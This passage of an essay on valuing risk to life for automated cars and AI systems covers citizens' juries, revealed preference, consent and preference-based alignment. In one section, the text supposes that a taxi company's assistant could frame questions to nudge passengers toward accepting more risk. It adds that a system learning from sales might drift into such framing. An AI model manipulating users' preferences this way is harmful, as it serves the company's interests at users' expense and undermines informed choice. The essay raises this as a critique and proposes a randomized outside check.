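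Later groups gave similar results. In 1998, 130 people in groups of four or five valued preventing a rail death 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death. Soon afterward, a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. In a follow-up, 150 people from the London commuter area gave a ratio of 1.003, and those who traveled at least 1,000 miles a year by rail gave 1.157. The crash may have raised the ratio, but the new sample also included more regular rail users. In 2003 the rail industry dropped its separate value for large accidents and adopted the roads figure for all accidents.

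These groups influenced policy, but the researchers did not ask the same questions before the discussions, so the studies can't show how much discussion changed people's minds. A project in 1995 and 1996 tested whether preparation would make people's answers about money more sensible. Participants discussed the risks in groups of five or six, gave individual interviews, and then met again to comment on the results. The amounts they said they would pay still varied far too little with the size of the risk reduction. When the researchers replaced personal odds with the number of deaths prevented locally, the problem got somewhat worse. Discussion may therefore be more useful for setting the relative weights in a car's planner than for setting λ.

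The rail industry also had to decide how much to spend on protecting people who break the rules, since more than three quarters of rail deaths involved irresponsible or illegal behavior. In the discussion groups described in *Reasoning about safety management policy in everyday terms* (Horlick-Jones, 2008), participants wanted to spend more on protecting passengers and workers than on trespassers and vandals. Respondents to later surveys valued saving an adult trespasser who was taking a shortcut 0.41 times as much as saving a responsible passenger. Researchers recommended using about 40 percent of the standard value for such cases, but the industry kept a single value because it doubted it could defend the discount in court. A car company that asked the public how to treat jaywalkers could easily get a similar answer and have the same trouble using it.

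### Changes of mind

A clearer measure of change comes from health care. Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999), in *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, recruited 60 patients in York for two two-hour meetings, a fortnight apart. After an opening discussion of how to set health care priorities, participants filled in a questionnaire without conferring. They answered three of its questions again at the end of the second meeting. In one question, participants judged whether each of 21 characteristics, such as age or smoking, should affect a patient's priority for treatment.

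At first, about half of the participants wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs. Across all 21 characteristics, most answers didn't change, but 105 later moved from higher or lower priority to equal priority, and only 17 moved the other way. Participants also became less keen on giving the public more say in these decisions, and more sympathetic to health managers.

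Group totals can stay nearly the same even when many people change their minds. Asked whether people largely responsible for their own illness should get lower priority, 40 of the 60 participants favored equal treatment in the first questionnaire and 39 did in the second, but 18 had changed their answers. An engineer choosing one default for everybody could ignore these changes, but a system that learns each person's preferences would have to account for them.

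The moderators offered no new information, so the changes came from conversation, from the two weeks in between, or from answering the questions a second time. Dolan and colleagues had no control group that could separate these causes. *Does deliberation make a difference?* used a controlled design and notes that researchers had not rigorously evaluated deliberative methods in this way.

### Whether the new answers are better

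A change of mind isn't always an improvement, and one possible way to judge it is by whether people know more. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared a deliberative ranking of homeland-security risks with a national survey and found the deliberative ranking better informed and less biased. Such a comparison can also reflect differences between the participants. In *A community jury study exploring the public acceptability of using risk stratification*, jurors understood many difficult concepts but still seemed to base some decisions on misunderstandings. Some were not convinced by data linking body weight to cancer. Others believed that all genetic risk of cancer comes from a single powerful gene, an idea that came up while no facilitator was present.

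Deliberation can also be judged by whether it produces consistent results. Morgan and colleagues had their risk managers rank the school's dangers directly and also by weighing separate attributes of each danger. The two rankings agreed reasonably well, though less so for a set of risks with high variance. Individuals and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about how much each attribute mattered. A group can agree on a ranking without agreeing on the tradeoffs between attributes, because when one danger is worse than another in every respect, any weights give the same order.

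A third study shows how people can discuss a risk carefully and still choose badly by their own standards. In *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (2007), Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues asked 78 people, in groups of about four, to choose between increases in their own risk of dying in different accidents. In a practice question, the yearly risk of death was 20 in 50 million for one accident and 550 in 50 million for the other. Participants had to choose which risk would rise by 10 in 50 million. They then said how large that increase could become before they would rather add 10 in 50 million to the other risk.

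Someone who only wants to stay alive should switch as soon as the increase in risk exceeds 10 in 50 million. But in follow-up interviews with 13 people who had done a shorter version of the exercise, the most common strategy was to raise the smaller risk toward the level of the larger one. One participant accepted an increase of up to 530, which would bring the combined risk from 570 to 1,100 in 50 million, while switching would bring it to only 580. The moderators had explained several strategies and pointed out the combined risk. Participants could give reasons for their choices, and some said that the total mattered to them, while others had hardly thought about it.

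Both risks fell on the same person, who gained nothing from making them equal. Equalizing them might be fairer if they fell on different people. A car that followed this participant's considered answer would be far more dangerous than necessary. It would be better to show the participant the two totals and ask again.

### Who asks, who speaks and who is missing

Moderators influence a discussion even when they try to stay neutral. Chilton and colleagues made sure every group heard at least three ways of answering, including equalizing the risks, even if no participant raised them. Participants may have taken this as a sign that all three were equally sensible. The moderators in York were more passive, and people's changes of mind there did not depend on their group. But the same two researchers moderated all ten groups, so any influence they had would have been much the same in each. A better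 test would vary the moderators and background material between groups. Organizers can also have parties with opposing interests, such as a cyclists' group and a taxi company, check the material in advance and use only what both accept as fair.

Confident speakers may sway the rest. *Evaluating community deliberations about health research priorities* reports that participation, measured by who spoke, was well distributed in 47 Michigan groups with 519 participants in total. But those groups had professional facilitators, and a person who speaks only as often as everyone else can still have more influence. The British transport studies collected private answers at the end, which at least allows a quiet participant to disagree.

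Deliberation may also produce different results when repeated. In *Reasoning in the valuation of health‐related quality of life*, a pilot study of how bad various states of health are, three groups reached three different outcomes, and one refused to set any weights. More time might have helped, but the groups may have disagreed about something that discussion can't resolve. The York study took its last measurement at the end of the second meeting, so it doesn't show whether anyone's new view lasted until the following month. Asking participants again after six months would cost much less than the meetings.

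The people who agree to take part can differ from those who bear the risk. Of 1,000 patients invited in York, 207 agreed. The 15 members of the panel that valued states of health were all white and had an average age of 64. Who takes part can change the result. After the discussions in York, 44 percent of nonsmokers wanted to give heavy drinkers lower priority, compared with 13 percent of smokers. A jury of car owners could be just as one-sided about pedestrians. Organizers can set quotas, and the Michigan project deliberately recruited more people from minority groups, but children and future residents would still not be on a jury about street speeds.

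Participants don't always vote for what would serve them best personally, however. In *Swiss-CHAT*, groups deciding what health insurance should cover didn't do so. They mostly cut treatments with little added value or proof and put the savings into long-term care. A similar willingness to consider others would help in decisions about risks to third parties, where the driver's own behavior is a poor guide.

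### From a principle to a speed

A jury could unanimously recommend that cars "put safety first" while its members still disagree about whether a car should drive past their houses at 30 or 50 km/h. *Solidarity and cost management* observes that public involvement in health coverage tends to address either general principles or single treatments, and leaves out the tradeoffs between them.

Organizers can deal with this by making people apply their principles. In *Treatment costs and priority setting in health care*, 41 Australians in six groups first considered general principles for dividing resources among equally ill patients whose treatments cost different amounts, then allocated a budget. Even after discussion, 30 of the 41 rejected the most cost-effective principle, and only a few gave the whole budget to the patients who cost least to treat. *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement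 of Healthcare* (Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues, 2020) describes a forum in which 24 people worked through eight cases over three weekends.

A town could do the same with speed limits. If lowering a limit from 50 to 30 km/h costs travelers 200,000 hours a year and prevents one death every two years, then at $20 an hour the town pays

(200,000 × $20) ÷ 0.5 = $8 million per death avoided

A jury that chooses 30 km/h for these reasons accepts a λ of at least $8 million, and one that keeps 50 km/h accepts a λ of at most $8 million. Engineers would work out the hours and deaths, and residents would decide which combination they prefer. This fits the view in the National Academies' *Deliberation* that analysis and deliberation complement each other. The jury's choice would also be useful to a car's designers, though the jury would have to consider injuries, noise and other effects of speed too.

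### Public input into the rules of AI systems

Some AI companies train models to follow written principles, and they could let the public help write those principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found only one step toward a participatory version of constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback based on a short list of principles. That exercise included only US citizens.

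Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale draw their own evidence from a survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how a language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also cite the Global AI Dialogues, an international project whose participants agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took "accessible" to mean good output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalization.

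If a company asked the public whether its cars should be safe, nearly everyone would presumably say yes, and the company would learn very little. Discussion could at least show what different people mean by "safe". Many respondents in the survey also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. A rule for cars could make the same distinction by setting a cautious default speed and letting the passenger ask to go faster, up to a limit.

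Dolan and colleagues put the cost of a citizens' jury at up to £20,000 in the 1990s, but AI could make group discussion much cheaper. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, for example, drafts a group statement from participants' written opinions and revises it after they criticize the draft. A company could use such a system to consult thousands of small groups about speed or following distance. The risk is that the same model would write every group's statements. Different human moderators' biases may partly cancel out, but a model that tends to describe safety concerns as "fears" and time savings as "benefits" could do so in every group.

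An AI system can also influence a group without arguing for anything. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes an experiment in which automated agents encouraged selected pairs of people in a network to cooperate, and cooperation rose across the whole network. That may be welcome, but a mediator could use the same technique to bring together the people most likely to agree on a higher speed limit.

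### Reflective dialogue as a source of rewards

A machine can help one person reflect and then use the conversation as a reward function. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that works as follows:

1. The user looks at a few varied examples of an AI agent's behavior and explains what is right or wrong with each.
2. A language model guesses which features of the behavior matter to the user, and suggests others they might consider.
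3. The user responds to the guesses and suggestions. If their view has changed, they can go back to the examples.
4. The system finds the new example it is least sure about and asks the user to judge it.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge further behavior as the user would.

In step 4, the system measures its uncertainty by

uncertainty = 1 − |P(acceptable) − P(unacceptable)|

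If the model gives an example a 55 percent chance of being acceptable to the user and a 45 percent chance of being unacceptable, the uncertainty is 0.9. If the chances are 95 and 5 percent, the uncertainty is 0.1, and asking the user about that example would probably add little information.

Blair and colleagues tested this with 21 people who judged whether an agent picking apples behaved respectfully toward others, and with nine who judged what a self-driving car should do when someone will be harmed either way. The conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average. Each participant then judged 50 cases, some of which the researchers used to test how well different methods predicted that person's judgments:

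| Method | Apple picking | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own judgments | 59% | 79% |
| Same network trained on everyone's judgments | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue improved on explained examples alone in both studies, though the second gain is uncertain because that study had only nine people. The dialogue did well with apple picking, where participants had very different ideas of respect, and it needed only four examples from each person. With the car, where people agreed more, 30 plain judgments gave better predictions than the dialogue did with six examples. The system used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so a current model might do better. Nobody in either study traded a small risk for time or money, so the dialogue's ability to find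 a λ is still untested.

The gain is also hard to interpret because participants judged the test cases after the dialogue. Several in the apple-picking study said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. Suppose the system suggests to someone that it matters whether a pedestrian crossed legally, and the person adopts the idea. The idea then appears both in the conversation and in the person's later judgments, so the prediction improves. The accuracy score would be the same whether the person had discovered something they cared about all along or had picked up the system's opinion.

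### An AI that shapes what it measures

Kanwal and Tran argue that this problem affects every method, because asking about a preference can change it. People judge a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the odds are the same. Choosing can also change what people like, especially when their initial preference is weak, as most people's views on a 1-in-a-million risk probably are.

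An AI system has more opportunity to do this than a printed questionnaire, since it can talk to the same person every day and adjust to their replies. A taxi company's assistant could open the conversation by asking what an extra ten minutes at home would mean to the passenger's children, or by describing a recent crash. Both could be honest attempts to help the passenger think. But a company that earns more from fast trips has a reason to prefer the question about the children, and a system that learns from sales could come to ask it more often without anyone intending that.

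Kanwal and Tran think AI systems can't avoid influencing people, so they want limits on that influence. People's preferences should develop coherently and without manipulation, rest on accurate information and remain ones they endorse on reflection. But the assistant that influenced the preferences may also have guided the reflection. For example, a passenger who has spent a month discussing the value of time with the taxi company's software may sincerely endorse a low λ.

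An outside check could use random assignment. Passengers would first choose between several trips with stated times and risks. A random half would then discuss time first with the assistant, and the other half would discuss crashes first. Both conversations would include the same facts, and everyone would choose again a month later. If the average λ was $5 million in one half and $9 million in the other, the order in which the assistant raised the subjects would have caused the $4 million gap. If both halves moved from $4 million to $7 million, the order would not explain the change, but the shared facts might. Someone other than the company would need to choose those facts, because the company could select ones that suit its interests.

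## Whether past choices should bind a machine

A car's designers could skip surveys and juries if the risks people already live with show what they find acceptable. In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, proposed using these existing risks to decide how safe new technologies should be. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, explain that Starr assumed society had reached an "essentially optimum" balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. Accident records would then show how much risk the public accepts for a given benefit.

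Starr concluded from such records that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. If a car applied this second rule to pedestrians, it would set their λ at 1,000 times the passenger's. In the earlier speed formula, a thousandfold increase in λ cuts the best speed by three quarters.

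### Starr's curves and the 1978 survey

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis with the same data and got different results. Part of Starr's evidence for a cube law was that miners' accident rates rose with about the third power of their wages. But most of a miner's wage is ordinary pay for work. After Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for that, accident rates rose in proportion to the rest. Across other activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit if the activity was voluntary and with about the sixth power if it was not.

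With those powers, the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks can't be constant. If it is 1,000 at one level of benefit, it is about 54 at twice that level. The involuntary curve also had only four points. Starr placed the one for natural hazards arbitrarily, because they have no benefit. Another point was for electricity, which Starr valued at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national output would fall without it. The size of the utility industry suggests a figure nearer $100. Otway and Cohen note that Starr included proper caveats, which people who cited the results often left out.

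Even if Starr's curves were accurate, they might not show that people accepted the risk. Starr saw that more people traveled by car as driving became safer, and took the level at which the risk settled to be the level society accepted. But incomes grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so rising incomes may have let many of the new drivers afford a car for the first time.

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues responded to Starr in 1978 by asking people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and the acceptable level of risk for each. Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists all nine, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, how much control they have over it, how new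 it is, how well they and scientists understand it, and whether it tends to kill many people at once.

Participants thought most current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits. Both findings count against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. Participants were willing to accept more risk from more beneficial activities, which supports Starr on that point. But Slovic and colleagues report that voluntariness mattered alongside familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

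Risks that people take voluntarily are usually also ones they understand and control. Skiers choose to ski, know the risk and control their own speed, so accident records can't show which of the three makes the risk acceptable. A passenger in an automated car chooses the ride but does not control it, so a designer who thinks voluntariness makes a risk acceptable will let the car take more risk than one who thinks control does.

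The League's members were not typical Americans, and they could ask for more safety without giving anything up for it. Someone can call the roads too dangerous and still oppose every speed camera. The survey shows that living with a risk is different from approving of it, but it doesn't establish the right level of risk.

### The case for following behavior

The case for following one person's choices is stronger than the case for following a society's accident record. A person who buys better brakes has chosen to spend money on safety, and knows things that an observer doesn't, such as how tight their budget is this month and how much they hate being late.

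Economists extend this reasoning to public programs. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* describes the standard view, which values a program at the sum of what everyone affected would pay for it. In its thought experiment, each household learns how the program would change its own safety and that of the people it cares about, then writes the most it would pay on a ballot. Governments seldom send such ballots, so analysts estimate the answers from people's behavior.

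Basing λ on people's past choices also restrains experts. Slovic and colleagues found that experts judge a risk mainly by how many people it kills in a year. Laypeople can estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their idea of risk also includes catastrophes and threats to future generations. Engineers who set λ by professional judgment could easily leave these concerns out, whereas having to start from passengers' choices would at least require them to explain any departure.

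Schelling went further and defended choices that turn out badly, describing an "inalienable right to make one's own mistakes". *Mismeasuring the value of statistical life* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2009) quotes this passage approvingly. Officials who correct every choice that seems uninformed may replace people's values with their own.

Suppose a driver believes speeding is four times safer than it is. This principle supports a car that tells the driver the true risk and then lets them speed, at least when nobody else is in danger. It gives much less support to a car that learns the driver's habit and speeds without mentioning the risk, because the driver then has no chance to make the decision.

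### Grüne-Yanoff's argument

Grüne-Yanoff grants that a government may act on its citizens' own attitudes to risk. He takes as his benchmark the principle that it should change a risk only if the people who benefit value the change enough to bear the cost. Supporters say this gives people more of what they want, respects their authority over their own lives and lets everybody's preferences count. He then asks whether a VSL inferred from wages can play that role. It would have to meet four conditions:

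- **Accuracy:** it measures preferences that people actually have.
- **Sensitivity:** it changes when a different setting changes those preferences.
- **Agreed compromise:** where people disagree, they have accepted the way of combining their preferences.
- **Relevance:** it counts the preferences of people who face the risk.

He is not troubled by some familiar objections, such as that a son who follows his father into the mines out of loyalty may be worse off for it. On this principle, the government should deliver what people want, not what is best for them. He worries more about mistaken and unstable preferences, but he expects them to be exceptions in familiar settings such as labor and car markets, because our ancestors could not have survived without judging risks reasonably well. This argument is weak when applied to driving, because highways are too recent for evolution to have prepared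 anyone for them, and fatal crashes are so rare that a driver can misjudge the risk for decades without finding out.

Grüne-Yanoff first objects to moving a value of a statistical life (VSL) from one setting to another. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration used a VSL from labor markets to value a rule on labeling trans fats. Accidents at work usually kill suddenly, while a bad diet causes slow disease many years later, and people may value avoiding them differently. Workers in dangerous jobs may also have grown used to danger. Grüne-Yanoff would allow transfers between settings that are similar enough, and recommends surveys where no similar market exists. He also cites a criticism of the EPA for using wages from risky jobs to value clean drinking water when people were already buying bottled water.

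Another objection is that the line a wage study fits through many workers' jobs may reflect differences between the workers rather than a tradeoff any of them would make. Suppose one roofer earns $40,000 and has a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death, while another earns $41,000 and has a 2-in-10,000 risk. The line between them gives a VSL of $10 million. Yet each roofer might accept an additional 1-in-10,000 risk for $300, which implies a VSL of $3 million. The second may earn more because of greater skill or a more profitable employer.

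An economist would ask why the first roofer hasn't taken the second one's job, which pays $700 more than the extra danger requires. If both can choose among the same jobs, each will change jobs until the slope of the line matches their own rate for small changes in risk. So the objection succeeds only when workers have different offers, as they often do. Grüne-Yanoff knew of no research that observed the same people before and after a change in risk, but Kniesner and colleagues had done this. Their estimate of the value of a statistical life fell by more than half, which supports the suspicion behind the objection.

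Even if we knew everyone's rate perfectly, we would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose seven people have a λ of $2 million and three have a λ of $12 million. The average is $5 million, so a measure that costs $4 million per death avoided appears worthwhile. But if all ten shared its costs and benefits equally and voted on it, they would reject it seven to three. Grüne-Yanoff objects that nobody agreed to the average, which is just what the usual technique produces. He doesn't claim that the majority must be right. A defender could answer that an average, unlike a vote, takes account of how strongly the three feel. This is a reason to propose averaging to the ten people, but they would still need to agree to it.

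The remaining objection is about unequal exposure. The usual average gives everyone the same weight, although some people face much more of a risk than others. Grüne-Yanoff would weight each person's rate by their exposure:

weighted λ = sum of (each person's λ × change in that person's risk) ÷ sum of the changes in risk

His examples include sharp crash barriers, which mainly hurt motorcyclists. Suppose 90 car drivers have a λ of $4 million for this kind of injury, and ten motorcyclists have a λ of $9 million. The plain average is $4.5 million. If only the motorcyclists are at risk, the average weighted by risk is $9 million, so a safer barrier that costs $6 million per death avoided becomes worth buying. The correction may usually be smaller. Jones-Lee estimated from survey data that ignoring the link between exposure and preferences makes the VSL at most 20 percent too high.

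Grüne-Yanoff thinks the VSL can still be useful in settings close to where economists measured it, among people who don't differ too much.

### Learning from one user or from many

The objection to transfer applies fully to a car that learns from one person, because the owner's job, shopping, driving and riding as a passenger are all different settings. Inferring the car's speed from the owner's salary has the same weakness as the inference from roofers to trans fats, and more data from the wrong setting wouldn't fix it.

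The objections about fitted lines and averages apply to systems that learn from a population. Using the earlier speed formula, with time worth $20 an hour, the seven people with a λ of $2 million would want to drive at 126 km/h and the other three at 88 km/h. A car set to the average λ would go 105 km/h, which suits none of them. If each person has a separate car, each car can learn its owner's rate and no compromise is needed. A milder form of the problem can still remain, since someone who makes one tradeoff when commuting and another when driving children has not agreed to a single rate halfway between them.

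A new owner has no record of past choices, so the company must start with a default. This brings back the problems of relying on the population's choices, but only until the car has learned more about the owner or the owner has changed the setting.

Unequal exposure to risk matters whether a system learns from one person or from many. A car that learns perfectly from its owner reflects the choices of only one of the people it puts at risk. It leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, and adding logs from millions of other drivers does not include them.

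### Choices made under poverty

The wage evidence suggests that workers with few options may take dangerous jobs for little or no extra pay. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that a parent who takes a hazardous job to feed a family is meeting a responsibility, and that it is a mistake to infer that the parent places a low value on their own life. An observer who makes that inference and then gives the parent less protection elsewhere adds to the original disadvantage.

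One reply is that ignoring poor people's choices can hurt them too. Suppose an assistant can book a $12 taxi or a $15 one that lowers the risk of death by 1 in 500,000. The safer taxi costs an extra $1.5 million per death avoided, so a passenger with a λ of $1 million would choose the cheaper one. If the assistant books the safer one because it considers that λ too low, the passenger is slightly safer but has $3 less for things they value more, such as dinner.

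Both arguments can be right because they concern different decisions. The assistant is spending the passenger's money and can't make the passenger richer, so it has good reason to respect the choice and can use λ to guide purchases within the passenger's budget. The taxi company decides what the $12 car is like, and the same λ doesn't justify that decision. The booking isn't evidence that passengers are content with poor brakes, since they had no chance to pick a cheap car with good ones.

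Surveys that ask what people would pay face the same objection, because poor respondents still have to consider their budgets. A researcher could instead ask respondents what they would want for a friend, or what they would choose on an average income, but they may find it hard to imagine living on that income. Deliberation works somewhat better. Members of a jury can ask why the cheap taxi has poor brakes and recommend a rule about brakes, which people can't do just by booking taxis. However, jury members still need to have time to attend.

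### Accepting a risk and imposing it

A driver can accept a risk for themselves without having any right to accept it for a cyclist. Suppose speeding up saves $2 of time and adds a 1-in-4-million risk of death for the driver and an equal risk for a cyclist. With a λ of $6 million, the driver's own risk costs $1.50, so speeding up seems worthwhile. Counting the cyclist's risk at the same rate raises the cost to $3, which exceeds the $2 saved, so the car should not speed up. But the driver's λ may not be the right rate for the cyclist, because it is only evidence of what the driver would accept.

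The philosopher John Broome raised a related objection in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). If a government knew that a project would kill a particular person, no ordinary sum would compensate that person. If it knows only that the project will kill somebody, a modest payment for a small risk may satisfy everyone. Broome argued that not knowing who will die should not reduce the compensation for a death so much. A company that sells millions of cars is in much the same position, because it can predict that a faster setting will kill people.

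Wolff's *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* compares two cases. In one, each of a million people has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. In the other, exactly one of the million is certain to die, but nobody knows who. The cases differ for a policymaker, since the first hazard might kill no one or several people, but each person faces the same risk in both. This supports the reply to Broome that people can reasonably accept small risks in advance, even when someone is sure to lose, but only for people who had a chance to accept or refuse.

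Defenders of ordinary driving usually add that the risks are mutual. Most drivers are also pedestrians, and everybody depends on deliveries and ambulances. A ban on imposing any risk without consent would end road traffic. This argument is reasonable, but it applies to some people better than others. A child who walks to school takes on risk from other people's cars and imposes hardly any. An owner who picks an unusually fast setting also benefits more from the arrangement than other drivers do.

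What pedestrians would pay for slower traffic also differs from what they would demand in return for letting it speed up. Wolff illustrates the gap with tickets to a World Cup final, which many people would refuse to sell for the highest price they would have paid to get them. Behavior can't settle which question to put to pedestrians, because asking what they would pay assumes that drivers start with a right to the higher speed, while asking what compensation they would accept assumes that pedestrians start with a right to slower traffic.

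Human drivers mostly make their mistakes one at a time, but one faulty update could affect every car in a fleet on the same morning. Wolff compares a steady stream of separate deaths with an imaginary nuclear accident that happens once in 100,000 years and kills 100,000 people. Both average one death a year, but it isn't obvious that they should have the same value. Drivers' acceptance of the risk of separate accidents therefore doesn't show whether they would accept the risk of a fleet-wide failure.

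Surveys have an advantage here because a researcher can question people who walk and cycle. But surveys don't guarantee good answers, as Jones-Lee's questions about protecting passengers showed. In a deliberative group, a cyclist can also reply to a driver who calls a risk trivial. Neither method secures the consent of everyone on the street. At best, they give the people affected a fair say in the rule, which a driving log does not.

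### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff admits to speeding on the highway while wanting the police to enforce the speed limit. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he explains such conflicts by distinguishing people's role as consumers, who pursue what they want for themselves, from their role as citizens, who judge what the community should do. Sagoff considers it a category mistake to measure a citizen's judgment by what that person would pay, because a view about public policy needs to be supported by reasons. If he is right, a car that learns from his driving would learn what he wants as a consumer but miss his judgment as a citizen that the speed limit should be enforced.

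An economist can explain the same conflict with a single λ. Suppose driving slower costs each driver $2 of time per trip and lowers that driver's own risk by 1 in 4 million. If all the other drivers slow down too, the risk falls by another 1 in 4 million. A driver with a λ of $6 million compares the options as follows:

| Option | Cost in time | Value of the added safety |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down alone | $2 | $1.50 |
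| Everyone slows down | $2 | $3.00 |

The driver will speed when deciding alone but vote for a lower limit that binds everybody. These are different choices, so making both involves no conflict of values. The example can't rule out Sagoff's explanation, since the driver might vote for the limit out of concern for children even if it made the driver no safer. But the difference between how people drive and how they vote doesn't by itself show that they have two sets of values.

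On either explanation, how people have driven is a poor guide for a company that sets the speed of a whole fleet. The company can slow down a million cars, which no driver could do, so its decision is more like the vote than an individual trip.

Citizens' judgments have a weakness too, because a single vote almost never decides an election. A voter can support a strict speed limit just to feel responsible and lose nothing, while a driver who slows down on an empty road loses time. A defender of revealed preference would trust the driver more, with some reason, although a voter whose side wins also has to live under the limit.

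A survey may avoid the problem if it asks people to answer as residents, for example about which speed limit their town should have, rather than as buyers of a safer car. But many people will think about their own commute either way, so the wording alone can't guarantee a civic answer. Deliberative methods are closer to what Sagoff has in mind, because organizers ask participants to decide on behalf of society and to give reasons that other people could accept.

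### Ability to pay

Adding up what people would pay gives more influence to those with more money. Imagine a safer street crossing that costs $6,000, split equally among 100 households. Ten rich households would pay up to $500 each and the other 90 up to $20 each. The total is $6,800, so the crossing is approved, although 90 households must each pay $60 for something worth $20 to them. If a council had money for only one crossing, the same method would favor a rich neighborhood over a poor one with equally dangerous traffic.

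A car that copies its passenger's tradeoff could create a less obvious inequality. Suppose one passenger earns four times as much as another, the value of time rises in proportion to income, and λ, the value placed on preventing a death, rises with an elasticity of 0.6. The richer passenger's time is then worth four times as much, and their λ is about 2.3 times as high. Under the speed formula, their car should go about 12 percent faster. With risk rising as the fourth power of speed, pedestrians near that car face about 56 percent more risk per kilometer because its passenger is rich, despite that passenger's higher λ.

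One defense of willingness to pay is that it is fairer than the method it replaced. Analysts once valued a life by the earnings lost at death, which could give a retired or unemployed person a value below zero. Willingness to pay counts what such people would spend on their own safety. Wolff points out that an old person with nothing left to contribute to the economy may still pay good money to avoid a small risk.

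Using the same high VSL for everybody can also harm the poor. If a taxi passenger with a λ of $3 million has to pay for every safety measure that costs less than $8 million per death avoided, the passenger buys safety at more than twice the price they would choose. Grüne-Yanoff quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks it would be disastrous for China or India to adopt the American VSL. Sunstein also calls it ludicrous to conclude that an aid donor should care less about risks in poor countries. The limited budgets of the poor matter when they pay for their own safety, but are a bad reason to protect them less when someone else pays.

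*A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) attributes the problems of economic methods to the political and ethical biases of the people who use them. That is partly convincing here, since an analyst can give extra weight to a poor household's dollars or use one λ for all pedestrians. But somebody has to choose those weights for moral reasons, and they can't come from the purchases. Without such a choice, the plain sum treats a dollar as equally important to everyone.

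Surveys about payment have the same fault. Questions that don't involve money, such as the standard gamble or comparing two ways of preventing deaths, avoid much of it, but their answers don't produce a λ in dollars. Each member of a jury has one vote, whatever their income, though education and confidence can still give richer members more influence over the discussion.

### The case against preferences as the target

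All these objections leave open whether an AI system should follow people's preferences once someone has measured them properly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that aim. They describe the usual approach to AI alignment as four views: that human behavior roughly maximizes the satisfaction of preferences, that rational agents maximize expected utility, that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

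They start from the claim that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. For example, a driver might always slow down outside a school. A system could record this as a high λ on that street. It would then drive slowly past the school in August, when the building is empty, and speed past a playground that the driver had never visited. A system that understood the driver slows down because children run into the road would do better in both places.

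Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether people's values always fit on a single scale. Someone may be unable to say whether arriving in time for a parent's last hours is worth a certain risk to a stranger. If the two options were equal in value, a tiny reduction in the risk should settle the choice, but often it doesn't. An inference program will still produce a number from whatever the person ends up doing. One alternative they mention is to represent a preference as a range. A car might record that its owner accepts a risk at $9 million per death or more, refuses it at $3 million or less, and has no settled view in between.

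Expected utility theory can't determine which preferences deserve respect, because it covers how an agent pursues its goals, not which goals it should have. A driver who consistently gives cyclists no weight still satisfies the theory. Preferences also change over time and conflict between settings, so an instruction to satisfy them doesn't specify whether a machine should follow its owner's habits from last year, their wishes when rushed this morning or their views tomorrow.

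One proposal is to replace preferences with standards suited to an AI system's social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Taxi drivers already work under such standards. A passenger can ask one to hurry, and a good driver will take the faster route but won't run a red light for a larger tip. The role limits which of the passenger's wishes the driver should follow. An automated taxi could work the same way, while an automated ambulance would need a different standard because its role is different. Learning from behavior would still be useful for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one thing for another, such as paying a toll to save ten minutes.

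A critic can object that a standard of careful driving still has to produce a speed, and every speed implies some limit on λ. The people negotiating the standard may disagree as much as their preferences differed. Drivers may also outnumber or outtalk everyone else, and then the agreed standard would look a lot like the habits it was meant to correct.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they aim to review the problem and suggest research, not to prove any one thesis. But the proposal does change how past choices are used. If residents are deciding how cars should drive on their street, evidence that most drivers go 40 km/h is useful because it shows how much longer their trips would take with a limit of 30. The residents can take that delay seriously and still choose 30.

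## Rules for acting when the estimates conflict

An AI system can often make a good choice without knowing a person's exact safety tradeoff, λ. Suppose an assistant plans a winter trip for a user who values time at $20 an hour. A mountain road would save three hours, worth $60, but is more dangerous than the highway. Dividing the $60 by the added risk of death gives the break-even λ. The mountain road is worthwhile only if the user's λ is lower than that.

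The table compares three levels of risk with the OECD's averages for four methods: $3.5 million for consumer markets, $4.2 million for contingent valuation, $6.5 million for choice experiments and $8.4 million for wages.

| Added risk of death | Break-even λ | Averages that favor the mountain road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $600 million | All four |
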